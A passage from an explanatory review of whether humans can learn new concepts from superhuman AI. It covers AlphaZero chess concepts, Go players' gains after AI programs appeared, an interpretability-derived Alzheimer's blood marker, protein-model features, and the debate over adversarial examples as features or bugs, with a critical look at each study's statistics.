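Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed for statistical conclusions. But they also report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error cannot be right if it describes the variation between concepts. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The least variable set of whole-number changes that fits this pattern and adds up to the total gain of 11 puzzles has a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven calculated from the printed figures. The result is still suggestive, because if the concepts had made no difference and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, there would have been eight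 or more rises about 5 per cent of the time.

So the players probably did get better at these puzzles, but it is less clear that they learned the concepts. After studying a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero rejects the obvious move, a strong player might well start rejecting it too. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that elite players already search for unobvious ideas routinely and so should be harder to influence this way. That is plausible, but the first grandmaster went from no correct answers to five, which is what one would expect from somebody who had worked out what kind of answer the puzzles required. The study had no control group, such as players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

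Another problem is that the scores measure how well a player predicts AlphaZero, because only AlphaZero's move was marked correct. That should usually be close to playing well, since AlphaZero is much stronger than the players. But one grandmaster objected to a puzzle in which AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance to g4, led to a draw. AlphaZero plays for the best result against perfect play, and a person may reasonably prefer a line that is harder for a human opponent to handle. Checking the players' own moves with a different engine would have shown whether they were good alternatives.

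### Known ideas with different priorities

Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar elements in ways that break with the usual principles. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in its starting assumptions about what matters in a position. It puts less weight on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. In one position, most players would continue attacking the black king with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead begins moving its queen and other pieces to the opposite side of the board. This plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

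I think these concepts can still count as new, even though a sceptic could call them old ones with new weights. Learning that material matters less than you think would only correct an old concept, but learning that it matters less in positions like *these* requires a player to recognise which positions are meant, a distinction they did not have before. If the positions really do have something in common, this is the third grade of novelty, a teachable concept.

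That last condition is the weakest part of the case. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what connects the two puzzles with the queen sacrifice and the pawn push. Their best description mentions tactics that use the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, which would cover a large share of good chess. Their graph of how the new concept relates to known ones links it to gaining space and recapturing material, which is reasonable but does not do much to narrow down what the concept is. If the players could sort shuffled puzzles by concept, that would be much better evidence that each set contains a single idea.

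### Putting the ideas into words

Schut and colleagues avoided language. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) instead asked whether language models can explain in words why one chess move is better than another, and devised a way to score the explanations automatically.

An explanation consists of motifs, which are yes-or-no properties of a position, each written as a short computer program. "White has a passed pawn" is a motif. To test a motif, Press and Golubev take a position from a master game and use Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, to play on from the best move and from a weaker alternative. This produces positive positions, where the player keeps the advantage, and negative positions, which follow the weaker move. They also add "nearby negatives", in which the player starts with the best move but goes wrong later. Because these look much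 like the positive positions, Press and Golubev can use them to rule out motifs that describe an irrelevant detail of the board. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" was true of every positive position and none of the ordinary negatives, but it was also true of the nearby negative.

The researchers show the language model four positive and four negative positions, then test its motif on 24 new ones: eight positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives. The generalization score is the lowest of the three accuracies, so a motif that is right on seven positives, all eight negatives and two nearby negatives scores 0.25.

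Press and Golubev first asked eight leading language models for motifs, and the average scores ran from 0.031 to 0.173. They then tried BinProp, a method in which a language model proposes one motif at a time and a program checks it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. The program adds the motif to a list if it is true more often in the winning positions and does not overlap too much with the motifs already there. Being ahead in material, for instance, is true of 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones. After 100 rounds, BinProp explains a particular move by choosing the motifs from the list that best separate the move's positive and negative positions.

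| Language model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 |

The improvement is large and holds for all eight models, but the scores are still low, and even the best system usually fails to identify what makes the good move good. Random yes-or-no answers would score about 0.35 on average. That comparison is a little unfair, because a real motif tends to give the same answer on similar boards, so when it is wrong, it is often wrong about a whole group and scores zero. Some individual motifs scored 0.875. Press and Golubev also found that sets of motifs with higher scores agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better, so the score does track chess knowledge.

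Most of the 192 motifs that BinProp found are familiar, such as extra material or a pair of bishops, but a few are odd. One of Opus 5's motifs is true when the share of legal moves that risk losing the piece moved is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent. Players may well have no name for this difference, which makes it a candidate for the second grade of novelty. It may not be useful to them, though, because nobody can count all the risky moves during a game.

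Press and Golubev showed pairs of explanations to 15 titled players, most of them one or two ranks below grandmaster. The same language model wrote both explanations in each pair, one with BinProp and one without it. Over 232 choices, the players preferred the BinProp explanation 59.9 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 48.5 to 70.9). The interval includes an even split, so the preference may be due to chance. Two players judging the same pair agreed only 63 per cent of the time. The players judged which explanation seemed better, but nobody tested whether reading it improved their play.

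BinProp finds properties that tend to occur in good positions. It does this without looking inside the engine, and Press and Golubev say that these properties need not be the engine's reasons. They also tested an earlier method that probes a chess network similar to AlphaZero for 21 human concepts and gives a language model the most relevant ones to write about. With Fable 5 as the language model, this method scored 0.051, barely above the 0.031 from asking Fable 5 directly. This is only one method, and a richer list of concepts might do better, but the result suggests that finding familiar concepts in a strong network is not enough to explain its moves.

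### What Go players learned from the moves alone

The evidence that people can learn from a superhuman program is much stronger in Go, where players had no concept vectors and mostly just studied the programs' moves. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes research by Choi and colleagues on the quality of individual moves in human games. Move quality was roughly flat until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

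The same review describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues with the comparison group that the grandmaster study lacked. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did. The soldiers were not a random sample, and military service presumably leaves less time for Go of any kind. But it is hard to explain the whole difference that way, and the timing is consistent with the programs having had an effect.

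Players could have improved by memorising good moves without acquiring any new concept. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that since 2017 human moves have much more often matched the choices of a program like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor, and suggests that people copy the program's solutions and pass them on. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites a remarkable increase in opening innovation between 2018 and 2021. This increase is compatible with copying, because an opening that is new to human play may have come straight from a program, and openings are the easiest part of the game to memorise.

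The middle of a Go game is much harder to memorise, because few games reach the same position. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how professionals played throughout the game between 1980 and 2026. They focused on strategic tension, their term for how much unsettled areas of the board depend on one another. To calculate it, they divided each position into groups of stones and contested areas. They then repeatedly added a stone at random and used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how each addition changed the likely owner of every area. Two areas are strongly linked if they are close together and their likely ownership changes at the same time.

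The links form a matrix, and the tension is its largest eigenvalue. If two areas have a link of strength 0.3, the tension is 0.3. If three areas are all linked to one another at 0.3, it is 0.6. So the measure rises when a player leaves open several fights that affect each other, and falls as they are settled one by one.

Tension in professional Go games was fairly steady until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed above its old level. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from AI to stop simplifying positions too early. General improvement doesn't explain the rise well, since stronger players' games normally have less tension than weaker players' games. Beginners' games have the most tension of any human games because beginners get into tangled local fights. When the researchers also considered the distance between successive moves and the number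 of stones captured, recent professional games were closer to those of strong programs than to those of beginners.

The main difficulty is that tension started rising about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues link the early rise to programs such as Crazy Stone, but those were far weaker than professionals, who had little to learn from them about strategy. Something else must have been raising tension in professional play, and it may account for part of the later rise too. The study also has no comparison group. It uses one of the programs, KataGo, to measure whether people have become more like the programs, although the researchers did check KataGo's maps of the board against another program.

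If professionals did learn this, they learned it incompletely. Their error rates still climb as unsettled fights accumulate in the middle of the game, while the programs' stay low. They also remain far weaker than the programs. AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, and no human has passed 3,900. In Lantz's *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse discusses a match in which the top player Shin Jinseo faced KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start. Shin lost the first game and won the next two. Three games are too few to estimate how much of the gap people have closed, and the handicap makes them hard to compare with even games.

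Chess players have also learned from AlphaZero by studying its games. The 2019 book *Game Changer* used them to identify AlphaZero's habit of advancing the rook's pawn to hem in a castled king. The idea can be described in a sentence, and finding it did not require examining the network's activations. To show that concept vectors add something, researchers would have to compare training based on them with the same number of hours spent studying AlphaZero's games with a good coach.

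## Biology: a blood marker and unrecorded protein features

In the chess studies, researchers could use a superhuman program to check the players' answers. Biology has no equivalent, so researchers have to check whatever they extract from a model against patients, databases or laboratory experiments. In January 2026, Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, and Prima Mente, which developed a model of human DNA called Pleiades, reported that studying the model had led them to a new class of blood marker for Alzheimer's disease.

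### DNA fragments in the blood

When cells die, enzymes cut up their DNA, and some of the fragments end up in the blood. In a living cell, DNA winds around spools of protein called nucleosomes, which shield it from the enzymes and so affect how long the fragments are. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that about 147 base pairs (the units of DNA length) wrap around each spool, and another protein holds about 20 more in place. The most common fragment is therefore about 167 base pairs long. Fragments also carry methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The positions of these tags differ between cell types, so they give some indication of which tissue a fragment came from.

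The largest version of Pleiades has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learned mainly by predicting the next symbol, either a base or a methyl group, in human DNA sequences. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports that the training data contains 1.9 trillion symbols and is proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the training.

To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente used blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had the disease, and the patients and healthy participants were similar in age and sex. The researchers kept only DNA fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types. Pleiades turned each fragment into a list of activations. A second network combined these into a summary of each region, then combined the summaries into one prediction for each person.

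Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that probes on Pleiades' last layer could predict a fragment's methylation and length accurately, and its place in the genome less well. The result for length is not surprising, since length is roughly the number of symbols in the input, and it doesn't show that the diagnosis depended on length. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used attribution to score its features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

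The researchers had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's and they had chosen the regions for their methylation. The nine features responded to length in different ways, and some may represent a property that is correlated with length rather than length itself. A stronger test than attribution would be to fix the nine features at their average values for everyone and see whether the predictions become much less accurate.

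Goodfire also found that the activations follow a U-shaped curve as fragments get longer. It suggests that the model represents some biologically important lengths in more detail than others. The evidence is weak, partly because Goodfire writes in one passage that the curve bends least at about 167 base pairs and in another that it bends most there.

### Testing the idea without the model

If fragment length is informative, a simple classifier should be able to use it without Pleiades. The researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions, for a total of 2,478 candidate measures. To reduce the effect of differences in how laboratories handled samples, they replaced each value with its rank among that person's regions. They then ran their selection procedure on 100 random resamples of the 81 people and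 kept the eleven measures selected in at least 90 of them. They combined these measures using logistic regression.

They tested the classifier on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, which differed in age, method of diagnosis and possibly in how the blood was collected and sequenced. They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, for example, an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the classifier scored the patient higher in about 122 of the 12 × 13 = 156 possible pairs of a patient and a healthy person.

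| Measures used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The scores for length and methylation differ by 0.23, but their intervals overlap from 0.56 to 0.79. This overlap does not prove that the scores are equal. Because the same people took both tests, the right calculation is an interval for the difference, and the published figures allow a rough version. If the errors in the two scores were unrelated, the difference would be about 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large in either direction about one time in six. In the example with 12 patients, each patient belongs to 13 of the 156 pairs, so one unusual person could move the result by up to 0.08.

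The evidence that combining all three helps is weaker still. The improvement over length alone is 0.06, and Goodfire also reports two other combinations, which scored 0.83 and 0.84. The best of six scores on the same 25 people is likely to be somewhat too high.

Among 2,478 candidate measures tested on only 81 people, some would separate patients from healthy people by luck. Resampling does not solve this, because a lucky pattern in the 81 people will appear in most resamples of them. The result on the second cohort therefore matters much more than the result on the first.

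On a Parkinson's dataset, the final classifier scored 0.51, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.62. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the marker may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that fails to transfer to new laboratories would also score about 0.5. Testing Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients whose blood was processed by the same laboratory would distinguish between these explanations.

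### An old measure and a new disease

Researchers have measured fragment length for years. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, trace the field's name to a 2012 patent that described shorter fragments in cancer patients. They also describe using fragment length in prenatal testing, because fetal DNA fragments tend to be shorter than the mother's. Cui, Du and colleagues (2020), in *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients*, compared 48 stroke patients with 20 healthy people.

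Goodfire acknowledges the work on cancer and says that nobody had systematically applied the idea to Alzheimer's. The finding is therefore at most a new relation between a familiar measurement and a familiar disease, which is the first grade of novelty. Goodfire fairly describes the contribution as choosing which hypotheses to test first. The model drew these researchers' attention to a concept they had not planned to prioritise, but biologists already had that concept.

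Other researchers were reaching similar ideas without looking inside a neural network. In *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, Annapragada, Foda and colleagues (2026) studied DNA fragments from 1,576 people, some of whom had neurodegenerative conditions. Fragment patterns changed across a range of diseases, although the researchers developed their classifier for liver disease. The study came out five weeks after Goodfire's, so the work must have started much earlier.

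*Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, an entry in a European data archive, reports that fragment analysis detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645 people. Its other groups are so close in size to those of Annapragada and colleagues that it is probably part of the same project. The entry gives no accuracy, so it cannot confirm the figure of 0.78, but it makes a real link between fragments and Alzheimer's more plausible. It also makes it less likely that the network was needed to find one.

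Both companies have an interest in the result, since Prima Mente built the model and Goodfire's business is interpreting such models. But they call the study an early proof of concept and discuss its small sample. They said in January that validation in larger cohorts was under way.

### What drives a model and what causes a disease

Even if the nine features drive the predictions, fragment length may not reflect anything about Alzheimer's. The review by Liu, Li and colleagues lists aspects of sample handling that can change fragment lengths, including the type of tube, the delay before processing and the storage temperature. In one common type of tube, a delay lets DNA leak out of white blood cells. If the patients' samples had waited longer than the healthy participants' samples, a model could have learned to detect the delay.

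Ranking regions within each person would remove a change that affected every region equally, but it would not remove the effect of extra DNA from white blood cells, which would change some regions more than others. Some of the 11 measures come from regions chosen for immune cells. The second cohort is a useful safeguard because the same accident would have to happen there in the same direction, but it is limited because the cohort has only 25 people.

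Even if the link with Alzheimer's is real, fragment length would be a marker rather than a cause. Yellow-stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but cleaning the fingers doesn't lower the risk. Similarly, short fragments in the blood might be debris from cells that the disease has damaged, or from an immune reaction to it. Goodfire found that some of the informative regions lie near genes already associated with Alzheimer's risk, but says their role in the disease is unproven.

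How much this matters depends on the purpose. A blood test only has to predict the disease reliably in new patients, whatever the reason, but someone looking for a treatment needs to know what would happen if a drug changed what the test measures. Neither attribution inside the model nor accuracy on a second cohort can show that.

### Protein features and the databases

The Alzheimer's researchers started with a disease and looked for whatever predicted it. Researchers studying protein models have instead extracted thousands of features and then tried to work out what each one represents. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines how the chain folds and what it does. ESM-2, a widely studied protein model, learned from these sequences alone. Its developers hid about 15 per cent of the amino acids in each chain, and the model learned to predict them from the rest.

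In *InterPLM* (2024, later published in *Nature Methods*), Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of ESM-2. The model has six layers of 320 units, and the autoencoders represented each layer's activations with 10,240 features. They then compared the features with 433 kinds of label in Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts record the known parts of proteins. A label might mark the amino acids that bind a metal, or a domain, which is a section of the protein chain with its own structure or function.

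| Source | Most matches in one layer | Different labels matched |
|---|---|---|
| Single units of ESM-2 | 46 | 15 |
| Autoencoder features | 2,548 | 143 |
| Autoencoder features after shuffling ESM-2's weights | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a control in which Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers that ESM-2 had learned and repeated the whole procedure. The matches disappeared, so they depend on what the network learned and are not just a product of the autoencoder. But hundreds of features in the shuffled network still responded to particular amino acids, so finding a feature that simple is very little evidence of what the model has learned.

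The standard for a match was fairly loose. Simon and Zou required an F1 score above 0.5. F1 combines precision (the share of a feature's activations that fall on the label) with recall (the share of labelled examples in which the feature activates). For labels covering a whole domain, one activation anywhere in the domain was enough to count it as found. This is reasonable because a feature can be informative without covering hundreds of amino acids. One feature marked just two positions in the domains of a certain enzyme family, and did so without error in all 45 test examples. But a feature that activates in every labelled domain can also pass with almost two-thirds of its activations elsewhere.

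Most features matched no label. Even in the best layer, only 2,548 features, a quarter of the total, had a match, and Simon and Zou say that fewer than 20 per cent of features across layers match a Swiss-Prot label. A larger list of labels does not necessarily help. *RumiFold* (2026) checks the features of a newer protein model against more than 9,000 kinds of label and finds matches for 13.7 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for an untrained dictionary. The 20 and 13.7 per cent figures are not directly comparable because they come from different models and matching rules.

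### What an unmatched feature might be

An unmatched feature may represent something that biologists know but Swiss-Prot does not record. For example, one of Simon and Zou's features responds to the hexapeptide beta helix, a coil-like structure found in proteins with different functions. The structure already has a name, but Swiss-Prot has no label for it. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) looks for similar matches between features and the local shape of the folded protein chain.

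Other features divide known categories more finely than the databases do. In the part of an enzyme where kinases bind their targets, Simon and Zou found one feature that responded to a helix and sheet just before the reactive loop, and others that responded to different places near the loop. These could be useful new distinctions, but only if the places do different jobs or help biologists predict something. Some unmatched features are probably by-products of training, since an autoencoder trained twice often produces different features.

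Simon and Zou also had Claude, a language model, describe 1,200 features using information about proteins that activated each one to different degrees. Claude then used each description to predict the feature's activation in other proteins. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72, and accuracy had little to do with how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot. Many features that lack a label can therefore still be described. But a description such as "responds to this family of bacterial enzymes" could predict the activations very well without explaining what the marked amino acids do.

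The number of unlabelled features depends heavily on the standard for labelling them. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents wrote biological descriptions for all 16,384 features of another protein model. If a written description is enough, every feature in that model is labelled, whereas a rule like the one in *RumiFold* leaves most features unlabelled. A language model can write a plausible description of almost anything, so the descriptions are more useful as hypotheses than as evidence of understanding.

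### Labels missing from the databases

If a feature normally responds to one labelled part of a protein but activates where there is no label, the activation may be an error, or the database may be incomplete. Simon and Zou describe three examples.

One feature marks a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in certain enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in InterPro, another database, which lists a Nudix motif in that protein. Another feature responds to a domain called peptidase S1, and InterPro also lists that domain in a protein where Swiss-Prot had no label for it. Both InterPro entries show that the protein contains the motif or domain, but not that it is exactly where the feature activated.

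The third example concerns enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Simon and Zou used the labelled binding sites in one protein to suggest where a sugar compound and a magnesium ion bind in others. These suggestions were unconfirmed, and Simon and Zou say that validating them would require further work.

*Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) successfully applied the approach on a larger scale, searching more than 20 sources of labels and comparing the structures of the regions that activated each feature. It identified at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a classification of protein structures. It also found that 615 of 10,240 features picked out similar structures in proteins known only from DNA in environmental samples. Because this pattern held in unfamiliar proteins, these features are unlikely to be accidents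 of the training data. The paper used them to match at least 8,077 of those proteins to better-studied ones.

These results are useful, but they are new examples of known concepts. Finding a Nudix box in a particular protein adds a fact about that protein, but biologists already knew what a Nudix box was, so the finding does not reach even the first grade of novelty.

A new concept is more likely to come from features that match no existing label. Existing labels are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the main database of short functional patterns in complex organisms contained only about 350 in 2025, because finding each one by experiment takes a lot of work. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) suggests using protein features to generate hypotheses about how proteins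 work.

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* gives an unusually testable example. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, and drug developers want them to stay folded when heated. The features associated with high melting temperatures marked several amino acids already known to help, along with "previously uncharacterized candidate stabilizing residues". Researchers could test these candidates by replacing them, replacing some of their neighbours in other copies as a control, and measuring the melting temperatures. A larger fall for the marked positions would show that the feature tracks a real property of nanobodies. By contrast, the confirmations of missing labels all came from databases and structural comparisons, which can only match a feature to something already described.

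An intervention can show whether the model uses a feature. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and Simon and Zou found features that respond to this pattern. When they increased these features at one glycine, the model gave a higher probability to another glycine three positions later. Features that respond to any glycine affected only the position where they were changed. The model evidently uses the periodic features to continue the pattern.

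A feature can match a label without having even this much influence. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (Haque, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) reports features in antibody models that closely matched biological concepts but did not reliably control what the models generated. Another type of autoencoder gave better control, but its features were harder to interpret.

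### A viral feature in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model of DNA from all the main branches of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports internal features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, the places where regulatory proteins attach, elements of protein structure, and prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on one layer and compared the features with standard biological concepts. Biologists had already named all of these concepts, though it is impressive that the model learned them from DNA sequences alone.

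Outside researchers have since tested the prophage feature on many bacterial genomes in *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages. In some genomes the feature was active only where there was viral DNA, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A neural-network classifier based on Evo 2 scored 0.680. That is a good result for a feature that nobody had trained to find viruses, but it also shows that "prophage feature" is an approximate label. The feature may track something that many prophages have in common and some lack.

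The Evo 2 paper also reports laboratory validation, but for DNA that Evo 2 generated with guidance from other models. Such an experiment can show that a design works, but not what any of the features means.

### Genes that are active together

Models of single cells are a reason for caution about inferring biology from a network. Geneformer and scGPT were trained on measurements of which genes were active in millions of individual cells. Both are transformers, so they contain attention weights, which set how much each item in the input affects the processing of every other item. A high weight between gene A and gene B can look like evidence that A regulates B, and the developers of both models promoted attention as a way to map gene regulation.

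But two genes can also be active together because a third gene switches both of them on. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested which explanation fits, using experiments in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed. If attention shows regulation, the genes that changed should have high attention weights with the turned-down gene. AUROC here is the probability that a gene that changed scores higher than one that did not.

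| Score | Leukaemia cells | Retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Simple correlation between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| How much the second gene normally varies | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The variation score does not depend on which gene the biologists turned down. It works because some genes vary easily and respond to almost any disturbance. Kendiukhov combined the variation score with each gene's average activity and the share of cells in which the gene was undetectable. Together the three measures scored 0.895 in leukaemia cells and 0.942 in retinal cells. Adding attention changed these scores by −0.0004 and +0.0001, respectively.

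In the retinal cells, attention was mostly an indirect measure of how much a gene's activity varied. It clearly beat correlation, but its score fell to 0.57 when Kendiukhov compared genes with similar activity and variability. Someone who had tested only attention and correlation could reasonably have been misled into concluding that Geneformer had learned about regulation.

Kendiukhov also switched off some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads, some of which match databases of known gene regulation much better than others. Switching off the 50 best-matching heads lowered the score in leukaemia cells only from 0.704 to 0.701, which could be chance. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. The intervention on the best-matching heads had worked, since it had a large effect on the model's outputs, but those heads weren't important for this task.

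The models still captured some biology, since their early layers reflected which proteins bind to each other and their later layers partly matched known regulation. Kendiukhov examined only attention and a few other components, so knowledge about regulation could be elsewhere in the network. The test also had no positive control, meaning a case where it recovered known regulatory links from real data. However, Posner and colleagues cite separate research in which single-cell models as a whole did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of such disturbances.

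Part of the contrast with protein models may come from the data. A mutation that breaks an essential enzyme tends to die out, so an amino acid that stays the same across distantly related species probably matters to the protein's function. Protein sequences therefore contain evidence about which changes are harmful. The evidence is imperfect because related proteins also share amino acids through common descent, and *RumiFold* reports that most of its labelled features detect a protein family or domain. But the cell data used to train Geneformer and scGPT contain much less evidence of this kind. They show which genes are active together but rarely what happens when one of them changes, so different mechanisms can fit the same data.

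Kendiukhov therefore suggests training on cells in which biologists have altered genes. The difference matters for medicine because a drug that blocks gene A to reduce the activity of gene B will fail if both genes are only responding to a third.

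## Images and language: features that work but have no name

Most of the features that Simon and Zou found in a protein model matched no known label, and it was unclear whether the unmatched ones were useful. Image recognition researchers have tested this kind of feature more directly by training a network on patterns that people can hardly see and measuring how well it recognised ordinary photographs.

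### A training set that looks mislabelled

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Adding a faint, carefully calculated pattern to a photograph of a dog can make a network classify it as a frog, although a person still clearly sees a dog. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these patterns often alter features that really do help to tell dogs from frogs. Many researchers had regarded the errors as malfunctions.

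Their definitions separate how useful a feature is from how easily an attacker can change it. Suppose there are two classes, with y = 1 for frogs and y = −1 for dogs, and a feature f gives every image x a number. The feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

and it is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the most damaging small change δ to each image:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) > 0

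The animal's outline might score 0.9 on the first measure. If a small change to the image can lower that score by at most 0.2, the outline is robust. A fine texture might score 0.3, and a small change might lower it by 1, to −0.7. Ilyas and colleagues call the texture non-robust because it helps classify ordinary photographs but points to the wrong class after an attack.

To test whether non-robust features are useful by themselves, the researchers took the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a wrong class for each image, altered the image slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the altered images look like normal photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They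 repeated the experiment with Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of a larger collection.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the best evidence, although its scores are the lowest. If the rule labels every dog as a frog, for example, a network that learned from the visible animals would call every new dog a frog and get almost nothing right. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, but this network was right 43.7 per cent of the time. It had learned to associate the faint frog pattern with the label "frog", and the same pattern must be present in ordinary photographs of frogs, or it would not have helped the network classify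 them.

The version with random labels is easier to explain away. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) reports that at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy could come from faint traces of robust features, such as a slight frog-like shape that the alteration introduced. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the fixed rule deals with this problem, because under it the robust features in each image consistently point to a wrong answer.

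### Some adversarial examples are only bugs

Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), the main reply, describes a way to fool a network without using any pattern that a new network could learn from. Nakkiran trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points, then altered each image to fool the original network while keeping the other ten correct. This should remove any pattern that networks in general associate with the wrong class, leaving only the quirks of the original network.

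Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with the fixed rule, using both standard alterations and the new ones. One set of tests limited how much each pixel could change, and the other limited how much the image could change in total.

| Alteration | Also fools a new network | True class, after training on it | Class given by the rule, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit per pixel | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
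| New method, limit per pixel | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, limit on total | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| New method, limit on total | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new alterations fooled the original network about 99 per cent of the time but hardly ever fooled a new one. A network trained on the altered images learned from the visible animals and classified dogs as frogs, matching its training labels. So a network can misclassify an image simply because of a defect.

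Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also report that networks trained under the fixed rule rely more on the non-robust features than on the visible ones. Nakkiran's figures support that for only one of the two kinds of limit, because with the limit per pixel, the network followed the visible animal more often.

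Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026) replicated the original experiment and proposed a way to distinguish the two kinds of adversarial example. They trained four more networks of the same design and measured how far the networks' average answer shifted between the original image and the altered one. They then divided this by the typical shift between an ordinary photograph from one class and an ordinary photograph from the other. A result of 1 means the altered dog differs from the original as much as a real frog does, at least as measured by these networks. A result near 0 means the alteration exploits a bug in the network under attack.

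They also found that the bugs are fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and changes of colour, standard adversarial examples still received the wrong class 95 per cent of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method received the wrong class only 4 per cent of the time and returned to the original class 86 per cent of the time. Very small alterations more often exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly changed non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between bugs and non-robust features, with many examples using some of each.

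### Hidden patterns or mixtures of familiar ones

The mislabelled training set is good evidence that networks use real regularities that people overlook. It is weaker evidence for machine-only concepts, because what a new network learns from it reveals these regularities only as a group, without isolating a single feature that someone could examine or name.

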